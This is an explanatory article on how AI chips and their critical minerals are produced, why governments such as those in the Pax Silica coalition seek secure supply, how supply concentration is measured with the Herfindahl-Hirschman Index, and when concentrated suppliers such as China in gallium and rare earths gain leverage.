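# Supply-Chain Coalitions for AI Hardware and Critical Minerals, and the Concentration of Power in AI

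## How AI chips are made and why governments form supply coalitions

A supply-chain coalition is a group of governments that coordinate policy, money or purchases to secure the supply of particular goods. In the mid-2020s, such coalitions turned to the chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), the machines that make those chips, and the minerals needed to make both. The most prominent is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. Its members hope to depend less on a few suppliers, especially China.

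Governments in these coalitions ultimately want to secure compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips in data centres. These chips, also called accelerators, are processors designed for training or running AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with notes, identifies two physical features of current designs: a large amount of very fast memory, and circuits specialised in multiplying matrices. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments have applied export controls, which are legal rules that forbid certain exports or require a government licence for them, to both AI chips and the minerals used to make them.

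### Why frontier AI takes so many chips

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers. To train one, a developer runs text or other data through the model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Almost all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which many chips can share if fast links join them. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations, and each chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The run would take about 8,000 years on one chip and about a month on 100,000 chips. These round figures are of about the right order for large models and good chips of the mid-2020s.

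Demand for compute has also grown much faster than individual chips have improved, so developers have to buy more chips. Training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era, or quadrupled every year, according to an estimate cited by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is. Developers also need compute after training, because every answer from a finished model uses some and they keep retraining, testing and updating. Chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

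### One chip, from quarry to data centre

The silicon in an accelerator from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, begins as quartzite, a common rock that smelters reduce to silicon metal in electric furnaces. China produced about 4.0 million of the 4.6 million tonnes made outside the United States in 2025, according to Schnebele (2026), in *Silicon*, a summary for the US Geological Survey. Much of this metal goes into aluminium alloys and silicones, but chemical plants purify some of it into polysilicon, the ultra-pure grade used for chips and solar cells. This purification is difficult. The operator of one American plant announced at the end of 2024 that it would stop making polysilicon there because it had failed to reach the quality and volume its customer required.

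The next step requires a second, much rarer kind of quartz. Wafer makers melt polysilicon in a crucible, draw out a large crystal called an ingot, and slice it into thin discs called wafers. The crucible must itself be made of very pure quartz so that it doesn't contaminate the melt. Two companies around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, produce quartz of more than 99.999 per cent purity, and Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, finds no economic substitute for most uses. In April 2025 China's Ministry of Natural Resources announced domestic reserves of over 35 million tons of high-purity quartz. Initial tests reportedly reached 99.995 to 99.998 per cent purity, which means at least twice the impurities of the Spruce Pine quartz. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, are major suppliers of the finished wafers.

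Gallium has no ore of its own. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 parts per million of gallium, which plants that process bauxite can extract as a by-product. Refining here means turning an ore or a by-product into a usable material. Nearly all the plants that refine gallium are in China, and the United States has recovered no primary gallium since 1987, according to Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026). Manufacturers combine the metal with arsenic or nitrogen to make compound semiconductors for lasers, light detectors and some integrated circuits. The main processor on an AI chip is made of silicon, so the gallium in a data centre is mostly in the parts beside the processor, such as the lasers that send data through optical fibre.

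Chip design is a separate process. Nvidia's engineers design chips with billions of transistors using electronic design automation software, which simulates and checks the circuit and prepares its physical layout. The main suppliers of this software are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). AMD is Nvidia's main competitor in selling accelerators on the open market. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips for their own data centres, and Huawei does so in China. Nvidia and AMD are "fabless", meaning they own their designs and pay other companies to manufacture the chips.

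The manufacturer needs machines that can print that design on a wafer. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography does this by reflecting very short-wavelength light off a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and it depends on specialist makers of lasers and optics. Other machines then deposit, etch, clean and inspect each layer. They come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Even a plant with the best lithography cannot produce chips without a qualified etching line.

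Fabrication, the making of the circuits, takes place mostly in Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the leading contract manufacturer of advanced chips; Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the other large companies with advanced plants. The work can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A shortage of one cheap chemical can stop a whole plant if the chemical must be extremely pure and the chipmaker needs months to approve another source. Japanese firms are strong in these materials, including photoresists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants necessary for AI chips at fewer than 20.

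A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking several memory chips and placing them right next to the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply essentially all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit with very dense connections. This step affects an AI chip's speed and heat, and how many of the expensive parts come out working. TSMC dominates packaging too, with a process called CoWoS.

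Contract manufacturers, mostly Taiwanese (Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn, Wistron), mount the packaged chips on boards and assemble them into servers and racks. The racks need switches, optical links and cooling before they can work as one machine, and a shortage of any of these can leave delivered chips idle. Most of the chips go to a few large cloud companies, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which use part of the compute themselves and rent out the rest.

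The last requirement is electricity, which a country can lack even if it owns the chips. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023. Akimitsu reports that a new power plant in the United States now typically takes about five years to get a grid connection, up from under two years in 2008.

The resulting division of labour leaves no one self-sufficient. The United States leads in design, software and much of the equipment, while Taiwan and South Korea lead in advanced fabrication. China dominates the production and refining of critical materials at the start of the chain, as the Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* (2026) also describes. Marciniak objects, with good reason, to calling any of these positions "supremacy", since each leader depends on several of the others.

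### Minerals in the chip and minerals around it

A critical mineral is a raw or refined material that a government judges economically important and at risk of supply disruption. The American list has 60 entries, according to a memorandum of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), and copper and silicon joined it only in November 2025. Silicon comes from one of the most common rocks on Earth, but even an abundant material can qualify because its supply can be disrupted at the smelter or the refinery.

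Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap* counts at least 20 minerals in a single graphics processor, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. Four of them come up constantly in policy debates about chips. Silicon forms the wafer, and gallium goes into compound semiconductors. Germanium, a by-product of zinc and coal, is less central to chipmaking, though some plants use germane, a gas made from it. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) ranks optical fibre for data networks and telecommunications as its largest American use, followed by infrared lenses and then semiconductors. Tungsten forms tiny metal plugs that connect transistors to the wiring above them, but *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026) reports that about 60 per cent of American consumption goes into hard parts for cutting and drilling. For at least germanium and tungsten, chipmakers are therefore small buyers in markets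 that other industries dominate.

Rare earths, graphite, cobalt and copper matter mainly for the machines and power systems around the chip. Rare earths (a family of metals that includes neodymium and dysprosium) are used to make strong permanent magnets for electric motors, some wind turbines and other equipment. Graphite and cobalt go into batteries, including those that store power for the grid, although one popular type of battery now contains no cobalt. Copper carries current in cables, transformers and data centres. The International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) describes how demand for these minerals comes mainly from electric cars, batteries and power networks. AI adds to that demand but is not its main cause.

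The groups overlap. Chips contain copper wiring, for example, and solar panels contain silicon. But the distinction helps show how quickly a shortage would cause harm. If chipmakers can't get a material that goes into the chip, they have to stop making new chips once stocks run out. A shortage of copper or magnets would more likely delay new data centres or power lines, and existing ones would keep running.

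### Cut-offs and control

One worry behind the coalitions is that a supplier may cut others off. This matters more than a price rise, because a manufacturer that can't get an input such as gallium can't make the parts that need it. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ per cent. Akimitsu argues from this that expensive gallium is hardly a threat to anyone, because its share of a chip's cost is negligible. The United States spent about $15 million on imported gallium metal in 2025, and doubling that bill would hardly affect the electronics industry.

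China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. American imports of germanium metal fell by an estimated two thirds in 2025, but imports of gallium metal more than doubled, at a price about 30 per cent higher, which shows that an export ban does not always cut off supply. China's April 2025 controls on seven heavy rare earths were more disruptive. According to the IEA, some carmakers had to reduce or temporarily halt production. China expanded the rare-earth controls in October 2025, then suspended the expansion and the gallium and germanium ban as part of a truce with the United States.

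The truce depends on short extensions. In November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare-earth controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China has the same fear, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

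The other worry is about power over AI itself. If frontier models need huge numbers of chips, and a few firms and governments decide who gets them, those few may also decide who can build frontier AI and on what terms. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, "Dependencies create power." An organisation that supplies a scarce input can influence every organisation further down the chain. Cloud companies are the clearest example, because they rent compute to AI developers while building rival models.

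It is debatable how much control over AI comes from controlling chips. Smaller models, cheaper computing and open-weight releases (models that anyone can download and run) all weaken the link. In July 2026, despite the American restrictions, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models. That figure covers one platform in one month, and heavily used models are not necessarily at the frontier. Still, it suggests that controlling the best chips does not give control over everything that depends on them.

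Some people concerned with AI safety see an advantage in this narrow supply chain. Because there are so few designers, plants and memory makers, governments could count chips, track them to data centres and perhaps enforce limits on dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases much of its case for monitoring on this concentration, but acknowledges that China's domestic chip industry complicates matters. Each new independent supplier would make a supply cut-off less likely but would also add another place to monitor. It is therefore unclear whether supply-chain coalitions spread power over AI or just transfer it, and whether a more diverse chip supply would make frontier AI harder to govern.

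## Supply concentration and how it is measured

Both questions depend on how concentrated supply is to begin with. To say that three suppliers hold a whole market is too loose, because the description fits three equal firms and also fits one firm with 90 per cent and two with 5. Economists usually tell such cases apart with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

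HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Three equal firms score 3,333, and the three unequal firms score 8,150. A single supplier scores the maximum of 10,000 (100²), while a market of many tiny suppliers scores close to zero. Squaring the shares makes large suppliers dominate the result. A firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, whereas ten firms with 5 per cent each together add 250.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers, meaning the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. An index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal suppliers. For the three lopsided suppliers, the effective number is about 1.2, which is closer to a buyer's experience than a count of three.

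### High-bandwidth memory as an example

In the last quarter of 2025 SK hynix had 57 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Samsung 22 and Micron 21, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). So:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

10,000 / 4,174 ≈ 2.4 effective suppliers

Most of that score comes from there being only three firms. Three firms with equal shares would score 3,333 points, so the differences between the actual shares add only about 840.

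These shares can change quickly. By the second quarter of 2026 SK hynix had 50 per cent, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the figures are rounded), which gives an index of about 3,900, down from about 4,760 a year earlier. Jie (2026) reports in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* that Samsung gained 12 percentage points in a single quarter by shipping more of its latest products. Because there are only three producers, the index cannot fall below 3,333 unless a fourth enters the market.

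American merger policy is the usual reference for what counts as high concentration. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies a market as moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, just above the upper threshold, and one of six scores 1,667, just below it. That threshold is a convention, which American agencies set at 1,800 in 1982, raised to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023.

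### The AI supply chain on one scale

Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for many steps of the AI supply chain, from the use of finished models back to minerals. Most of the figures for cloud services and chips come from trade trackers, those for mineral production come from the US Geological Survey, and most of those for refining come from the IEA and industry bodies. Akimitsu published the data and code, so anyone can trace a figure to its source. The values are those available in July 2026, although many are for 2025 and some refining shares are for 2024. The effective numbers in the table are calculated from the indices.

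| Step | Suppliers counted by | Leading share | HHI | Effective suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model usage | firm | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | firm | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | firm | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | firm | 57% (SK hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cobalt refining | country | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
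| Advanced packaging | firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | country | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | country | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | country | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | firm | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu's main conclusion is that concentration is modest near the user, where regulators pay most attention, and severe further up the supply chain, where competition authorities can do little. A merger review can't create a second maker of EUV lithography machines and has no authority over a foreign state's refineries.

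Akimitsu grades the quality of each figure. "Measured" values come from official statistics or primary counts, as with gallium production by country. "Derived" values are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" values, such as the cobalt refining shares, are documented estimates with stated assumptions. "Proxy" values stand in for quantities that nobody has measured directly, as cloud revenue does for installed computing capacity. Model usage is also a proxy, taken from the routing service OpenRouter on 20 July 2026. That data omits companies that buy directly from a model's developer, and those companies may well choose different models.

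Many sources group small suppliers together as "others". Akimitsu includes this group in the market total but doesn't square its share, in effect assuming that it consists of countless tiny suppliers. This makes the index a lower bound. For packaging, the assumption hardly matters, because the true value must lie between 8,100 (TSMC's 90 per cent share, squared) and 8,200 (if a single rival had the other 10 per cent).

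That example also shows how little information some entries contain. The scores for packaging and for cobalt, rare-earth and graphite refining are just the leader's share squared, so a score of 8,100 adds nothing to the fact that the leader holds 90 per cent. Akimitsu could have used the same method to score AI accelerators, which have no index in the study. One firm supplies about 86 per cent of them, so the index is at least 7,396. This would have put a very high value in the middle of the chain, next to design software at 2,030. Copper mining scores only 1,206, lower than cloud services. Concentration is generally higher upstream, but it does not rise at every step.

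### Firms or countries

More seriously, the table mixes two units, countries and companies. The gallium entry counts China as one supplier. If ten Chinese companies split China's 99 per cent share equally, an index calculated by company would be about 980, lower than the figure for model usage. The cloud infrastructure entry counts companies separately, but the three leading ones are all American. Counting them by the country of their headquarters would raise the score from 1,410 to at least 3,969.

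Whether concentration is rising or falling can depend on whether it is measured by firm or by country. Samsung's gains in early 2026 made the HBM market less concentrated by firm. But Samsung and SK hynix are both South Korean, and their combined share rose from 79 to about 82 per cent, so the index by country rose from about 6,700 to a little over 7,000.

Concentration is hardest to measure for frontier models because the result depends on whether they are grouped by developer or by country. Akimitsu uses a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, and puts the index for model developers at about 490 in 2025, equivalent to a market of about 20 equal-sized firms. When the same models are grouped by the developer's country, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The market thus has many competing developers but is also a contest between two states,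 the United States and China.

The 2026 value is shaky, as Akimitsu acknowledges, because it covers only 23 models released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce exactly 5,539, and moving two models from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 4,930. The last full year, 2025, is a better guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in that year's sample and American ones 68, which gives an index between 4,040 and 4,150. This is still more than eight times the index by firm for the same year.

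Both figures count releases, so a model that hardly anyone uses gets the same weight as a very popular one. The OpenRouter data measure usage instead, but they cover only one platform. In July 2026 Chinese models had about 66 per cent of usage there and American models 33 per cent. The index was roughly 5,400 by country and 1,149 by provider.

Akimitsu's conclusion depends on whether concentration is measured by firm or by country throughout the chain. Measured by firm, concentration rises as steeply from model usage to EUV lithography as the table suggests, but the mineral figures can't be included in the comparison. Measured by country, the minerals can be included, but cloud services and models are already at around 4,000 and 5,400. The user's end of the chain is therefore unconcentrated only when measured by firm. Governments that join supply coalitions worry mostly about other governments,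 so the country figures are usually the relevant ones for them.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index can reasonably be calculated from countries' shares. Albert Hirschman, one of the two economists it is named after, introduced it in 1945, in work on how large states turn trade into political power. But grouping a country's firms together makes sense only to the extent that its government can make them act together. China's government licenses gallium exports, so it can treat its refineries as one supplier. It cannot control the supply of an open-weight model in this way once people abroad have downloaded it. A 66 per cent share of model usage therefore gives a government much less control than the same share of a metal's supply would.

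### From the ground to the refinery

To test whether geology explains this concentration, Akimitsu compared reserves, mining and refining for each mineral. Reserves are the part of a deposit that companies could extract profitably at current prices and with current technology, so they grow when prices rise. All indices in this comparison measure concentration by country.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
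|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | not available |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

The index rises at every stage with available data. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves but mines 78 per cent of the natural graphite and processes 93 per cent. It has 1.3 per cent of cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the metal. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either. Akimitsu concludes that people created these bottlenecks and that policy can therefore change them.

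The mining figures are for 2025, but three of the four refining figures are for 2024. This difference matters little for rare earths, because China's share of processing would have to drop from 90 to about 71 per cent before the refining index fell to the mining index. It matters more for cobalt, where a drop from 79 to about 75 per cent would be enough. The refining scores for cobalt, graphite and rare earths count only the leading country, so the true gaps are probably somewhat wider than the table shows.

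Gallium provides the best evidence for Akimitsu's view. It is a by-product with no reported reserves, and it is available wherever there is bauxite. According to Schnebele, primary production stopped in Kazakhstan in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016, and most likely in Ukraine in 2022. Producers in the first three countries gave up when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared, not because they had run out of ore. Akimitsu also cites an estimate that plants already processing bauxite and zinc could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces. Similarly, manufacturers make synthetic graphite from petroleum coke, without needing a graphite mine, yet China produces 91 to 94 per cent of the battery-grade material.

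For other minerals, geology explains part of the concentration. China has slightly more than half of the world's reserves of both tungsten and rare earths, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo has half of the cobalt. Of the five minerals in the table, only copper has a reserve concentration below the 1,800 line. Geology gave some countries an early lead, which mining and especially refining then widened. Congo mines 73 per cent of the world's cobalt, but China does most of the refining. A new mine outside Congo would therefore not reduce dependence on Chinese refining if it sent its ore to China.

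Governments cannot quickly undo supply concentration that took decades to build. A new mine typically needs ten years or more from discovery to first production. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* attributes over three-quarters of the growth in refined supply over the past two years to the leading refiners (Indonesia for nickel and China for the other main energy minerals). Rare earths were an exception, as new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia slightly reduced the concentration of refining between 2023 and 2025, according to the IEA. The capacity outside China is still fairly small, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a bulletin from BOFIT, an institute of the Bank of Finland.

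### What the index leaves out

The usefulness of a concentration index depends on how the market is defined. HBM is a type of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Based on Counterpoint Research figures, the index for the second quarter of 2026 was about 2,750 for all DRAM and 3,900 for HBM alone. The Chinese company CXMT had 10 per cent of the DRAM market, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. It doesn't appear in the HBM figures, so China counts as a supplier only when the market is defined as all DRAM.

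Akimitsu defends narrow boundaries by arguing that each step in the table has few or no ready substitutes, but the right boundary depends on how long a buyer can wait. The argument is sound for a company that needs HBM this quarter, since ordinary DRAM won't do. It is less convincing over several years, because a firm that makes one kind of memory may learn to make the other.

A high score also does not prove market power, the ability to raise prices or dictate terms. Akimitsu describes 1,800 as the level at which American agencies presume a merger to be anticompetitive, but under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the merger must also add more than 100 points, and the companies can rebut the presumption. TSMC's 90 per cent share of packaging triggers no presumption by itself. A firm may have grown large because its product is better, and its customers may be powerful too. For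 example, SK hynix built its lead in HBM largely by supplying Nvidia, a customer it would be reluctant to offend.

The index also doesn't measure spare capacity, stocks, or the time a buyer needs to approve another supplier. If SK hynix's plants stopped while Samsung and Micron were already running at full capacity, half the world's HBM would be missing, even though the effective number of suppliers is 2.6. Supply can also continue when the score is high, as with gallium, which scores 9,804 but kept reaching the United States despite China's export ban.

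People in policy debates often call a concentrated step in a supply chain a chokepoint. The term properly means a step controlled by one or a few suppliers that buyers cannot replace in the time that matters. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures only the number and size of the suppliers, so analysts have to assess separately, for each material and machine, whether buyers can replace them.

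### Counting relationships instead of sales

In November 2026, Cen and colleagues studied concentration differently, by mapping who deals with whom in the AI industry, starting with 36 developers of large models. They ran Google searches for each developer, month by month from November 2022, and collected over 13,000 public documents. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between organisations, such as a supply contract, an investment or a partnership. After cleaning, the map had 4,520 organisations and more than 37,000 links.

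Cen and colleagues then calculated an HHI from each company's share of the documented relationships. Converted to the 10,000-point scale, it is 200 for the whole network, 540 for computing hardware, 360 for models and 260 for data. These scores are not comparable with Akimitsu's much higher ones, because a contract worth billions and a small pilot project each count as one relationship. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

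The order of the scores is more informative, since hardware again scores as more concentrated than models. This weakly supports Akimitsu. The researchers searched separately for each of 36 model developers, which guarantees that the model part of the map has many well-documented companies. Nvidia and Huawei were among the 36, but TSMC, ASML and the three HBM makers were not. The sources are also mostly in English, which probably leaves Chinese suppliers underrepresented.

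It is unclear from the map whether concentration is rising. Cen and colleagues say that it is, and they find increases in both the share of relationships held by the top tenth of companies and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. But they also report a rise in the effective number of companies, which means that the HHI has fallen. These results are compatible because, as small firms join the industry, the gap between the largest companies and the typical company grows even while activity spreads over more companies.

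The study's most useful contribution may be its search for companies that connect otherwise separate parts of the industry. The researchers sorted the network into clusters of closely linked organisations and counted each company's partners outside its own cluster. In computing hardware, Nvidia had the most such partners, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. TSMC was eighth with 27. ASML, despite its monopoly, was not in the top ten because it sells very expensive machines to a handful of chipmakers and so has few relationships to count.

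## When a concentrated supplier can use its position as leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another party's behaviour by threatening to withhold something it needs. A large market share does not guarantee leverage. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, yet American imports of the metal more than doubled in the year after China banned gallium exports to the United States. China's share of rare-earth processing is lower, about 90 per cent, but when China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths in April 2025, carmakers in Europe and the United States had to shut down production lines.

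### From dependence to power

Albert Hirschman, one of the two economists behind the concentration index, argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a government can use trade as an instrument of power when the trade matters more to the other country than to its own. If trade between two countries makes up half of the smaller one's exports and 1 per cent of the larger one's, either government can stop it, but only the smaller country would suffer badly, so only the larger one can make a useful threat. Hirschman called this the "influence effect". Trade also has a "supply effect", because a country can use it to build stocks and to shift its purchases towards reliable partners. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect in today's stockpiling of rare earths.

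Hirschman's argument concerns pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019) examine networks in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. Hubs grow because newcomers join whatever system others already use. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one guard can observe everyone. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. They call both practices weaponised interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

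A state with a hub on its territory also needs domestic institutions that let it use the hub as leverage. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could make American internet companies hand over data, but lacked the institutions to order them to cut off other states. In financial messaging, the United States and its European allies could both obtain data and cut off other states, provided they agreed.

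Critical minerals fit this theory only partly. Farrell and Newman treat ordinary dependence on a foreign supplier as a separate source of power, and they doubt that their argument applies to commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Gallium has few suppliers, but no hub that other countries' dealings must pass through. Hirschman's account better describes China refusing to sell gallium to an American company, while Farrell and Newman's applies if China forbids a Japanese company to sell Americans a product containing Chinese rare earths. China announced a rule of this kind in October 2025.

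Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, use a formal model to explain why large countries gain by combining their threats. A firm in the model buys inputs from several suppliers and pays after delivery. Courts cannot fully enforce payment, so the firm could keep some of the money. It pays because a supplier that it cheats will never deal with it again. Each supplier therefore accepts an order only if

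gain from not paying ≤ β × (future value with all suppliers − future value without this one)

where β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to the future.

A joint threat can deter a firm from cheating a supplier that could not deter it alone. In a hypothetical example, a firm would gain 6 by cheating supplier A and lose future business worth 5, so A refuses its order. It would gain only 2 by cheating supplier B and also lose 5, so B fills its order. If a government makes A and B act together, a firm that cheats either one loses its future business with both. Cheating both would then gain the firm 8 but lose it 10, so it pays, and both suppliers can fill its orders.

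The arrangement leaves the firm better off, so the government can ask for something in return, such as a higher price, a political concession or a promise not to buy from a rival. If the government asks for more than the arrangement is worth to the firm, the firm refuses. Clayton and colleagues call this limit the government's "Micro-Power", and they show that a dominant country, or hegemon, never loses by combining all the threats it can. An extension of their model covers the blunter threat of cutting off a firm that refuses. Inputs are most useful for making threats when they are widely used, valuable to the buyer and hard to replace, and they give rare earths as an example.

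In this model, nobody has to carry out a threat, because both sides know exactly how much harm a refusal would cause. In 2025, neither China nor the United States knew how much a refusal would harm the other, and both countries carried out several threats.

### Five conditions

Taken together, these works suggest five conditions for leverage. Buyers must have no substitute they could bring into use in time, and their stocks must be too small to cover the gap. The government making the threat must have legal control over the supply, including some control over where goods go after export. Its threat must be credible, and it must be able to withstand the consequences of carrying it out.

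Legal control matters because most concentrated suppliers are private companies. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines gives leverage to the Dutch government, which licenses their export, and to any government that can influence the Dutch. In a separate paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger note that a hegemon can often pressure either a foreign firm or that firm's government, using lithography exports to China as their example.

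For a threat to cut off sales to work, the buyer must believe that sales will stop if it refuses and continue if it complies. If buyers expect the supplier to cut them off anyway, they have no reason to make concessions.

Cutting off exports costs some suppliers in the AI supply chain far more than others. American gallium imports are worth only about $15 million a year, so Chinese refiners would lose little revenue from a complete embargo, whereas a country that withholds AI chips gives up large revenues. China can therefore threaten to withhold minerals at a much lower cost than the United States can threaten to withhold chips.

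### Why losing the input is worse than paying more

The price of a mineral is a poor guide to the harm a cut-off would do. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the amount of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost is θ = px / C. Akimitsu applies a standard result from the theory of cost:

∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

A 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. The manufacturer may respond by using less of the input, but this makes almost no difference for a small price rise, because the manufacturer was already using the cheapest mix. For a large price rise, the formula gives an upper limit on the increase in cost. If an input accounts for 0.1 per cent of the cost and its price rises tenfold, the product's cost rises by at most 0.9 per cent. For an input with a 40 per cent share, a price rise of about 2 per cent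 would have the same effect.

Because gallium makes up such a small share of buyers' costs, the danger is a cut-off rather than a high price. But the small share also makes a complete cut-off harder to achieve, since a buyer who would hardly notice a tenfold price increase can afford to pay middlemen generously to get round a ban.

The harm from a cut-off depends on how much stock the buyer holds and how long it takes to replace the lost supply. Suppose a factory holds enough stock for S months of normal use and loses a fraction f of its supply. It draws f months' worth of material from the stock each month, so the stock lasts S/f months. If the factory needs R months to start using another supplier, it runs short for R − S/f months, or not at all if the stock lasts long enough. During a shortage it loses a fraction f of its output, so the total loss is fR − S months of production.

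With a stock of three months and a replacement time of twelve, the results are:

| Supply lost | Stock lasts | Time exposed | Production lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 months | 9 months | 9 months' worth |
| 50% | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months' worth |
| 25% | 12 months | none | none |

If half the material leaks through, the damage falls by two thirds, so a government that wants leverage has to control resale. The factory can also make its stock last longer by using less material. If it loses half its supply but uses 20 per cent less material per product, it draws only 0.3 months' worth from the stock each month, and the stock lasts ten months instead of six.

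The example is too kind to buyers in one respect. In a real shortage, companies hoard, which leaves less for everyone else.

### Gallium and germanium

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in 2023. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip technology, China's Ministry of Commerce issued Announcement No. 46. According to the law firm Pillsbury, its first article prohibits exports of all dual-use items (those with civilian and military uses) to American military users. Under the second, officials would in principle refuse every licence to export gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States, and examine graphite exports more strictly.

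Akimitsu reports that the price of gallium outside China rose sharply, yet American imports grew in the first full year of the ban. In the terms of the invented example, f was below zero. China makes nearly all primary gallium, so the additional metal must have come from stocks, recycled scrap or Chinese material resold by companies in other countries. The ban failed on legal control because it was aimed at one destination, and buyers for whom gallium was a tiny share of costs could easily pay a premium of 30 per cent.

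Imports of germanium metal fell by an estimated two thirds under the same ban. Some of that fall may reflect buyers using up stocks or recycling more, so factories did not necessarily run short. The loss of supply was still much larger than any seen in gallium, which shows that the same ban can affect two metals very differently.

Neither metal won China an obvious concession on its own. The United States did not withdraw the chip controls of December 2024 in response.

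### Rare earths

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad new tariffs, China added seven medium and heavy rare earths to its control list: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The measure, Announcement No. 18, also covers their alloys and compounds, and permanent magnets that contain some of them.

Exports of rare earths and magnets fell sharply, and several car production lines in the United States and Europe shut down (S&P Global, *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns*, 2026). Exports recovered in June and July 2025 as trade tensions eased, but European car-parts makers complained of inconsistent and unpredictable licensing throughout the second half of the year.

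These controls met the conditions that the gallium ban had not. They required a licence for every destination, so American companies couldn't simply buy from a trader in a third country. Substitutes were poor. Akimitsu reports that magnets made without rare earths have roughly a tenth of the strength of neodymium magnets, and that recyclers collect less than 5 per cent of old magnets. Car factories also keep small stocks, and a missing magnet can keep a car from being finished even though it is a tiny part of the price.

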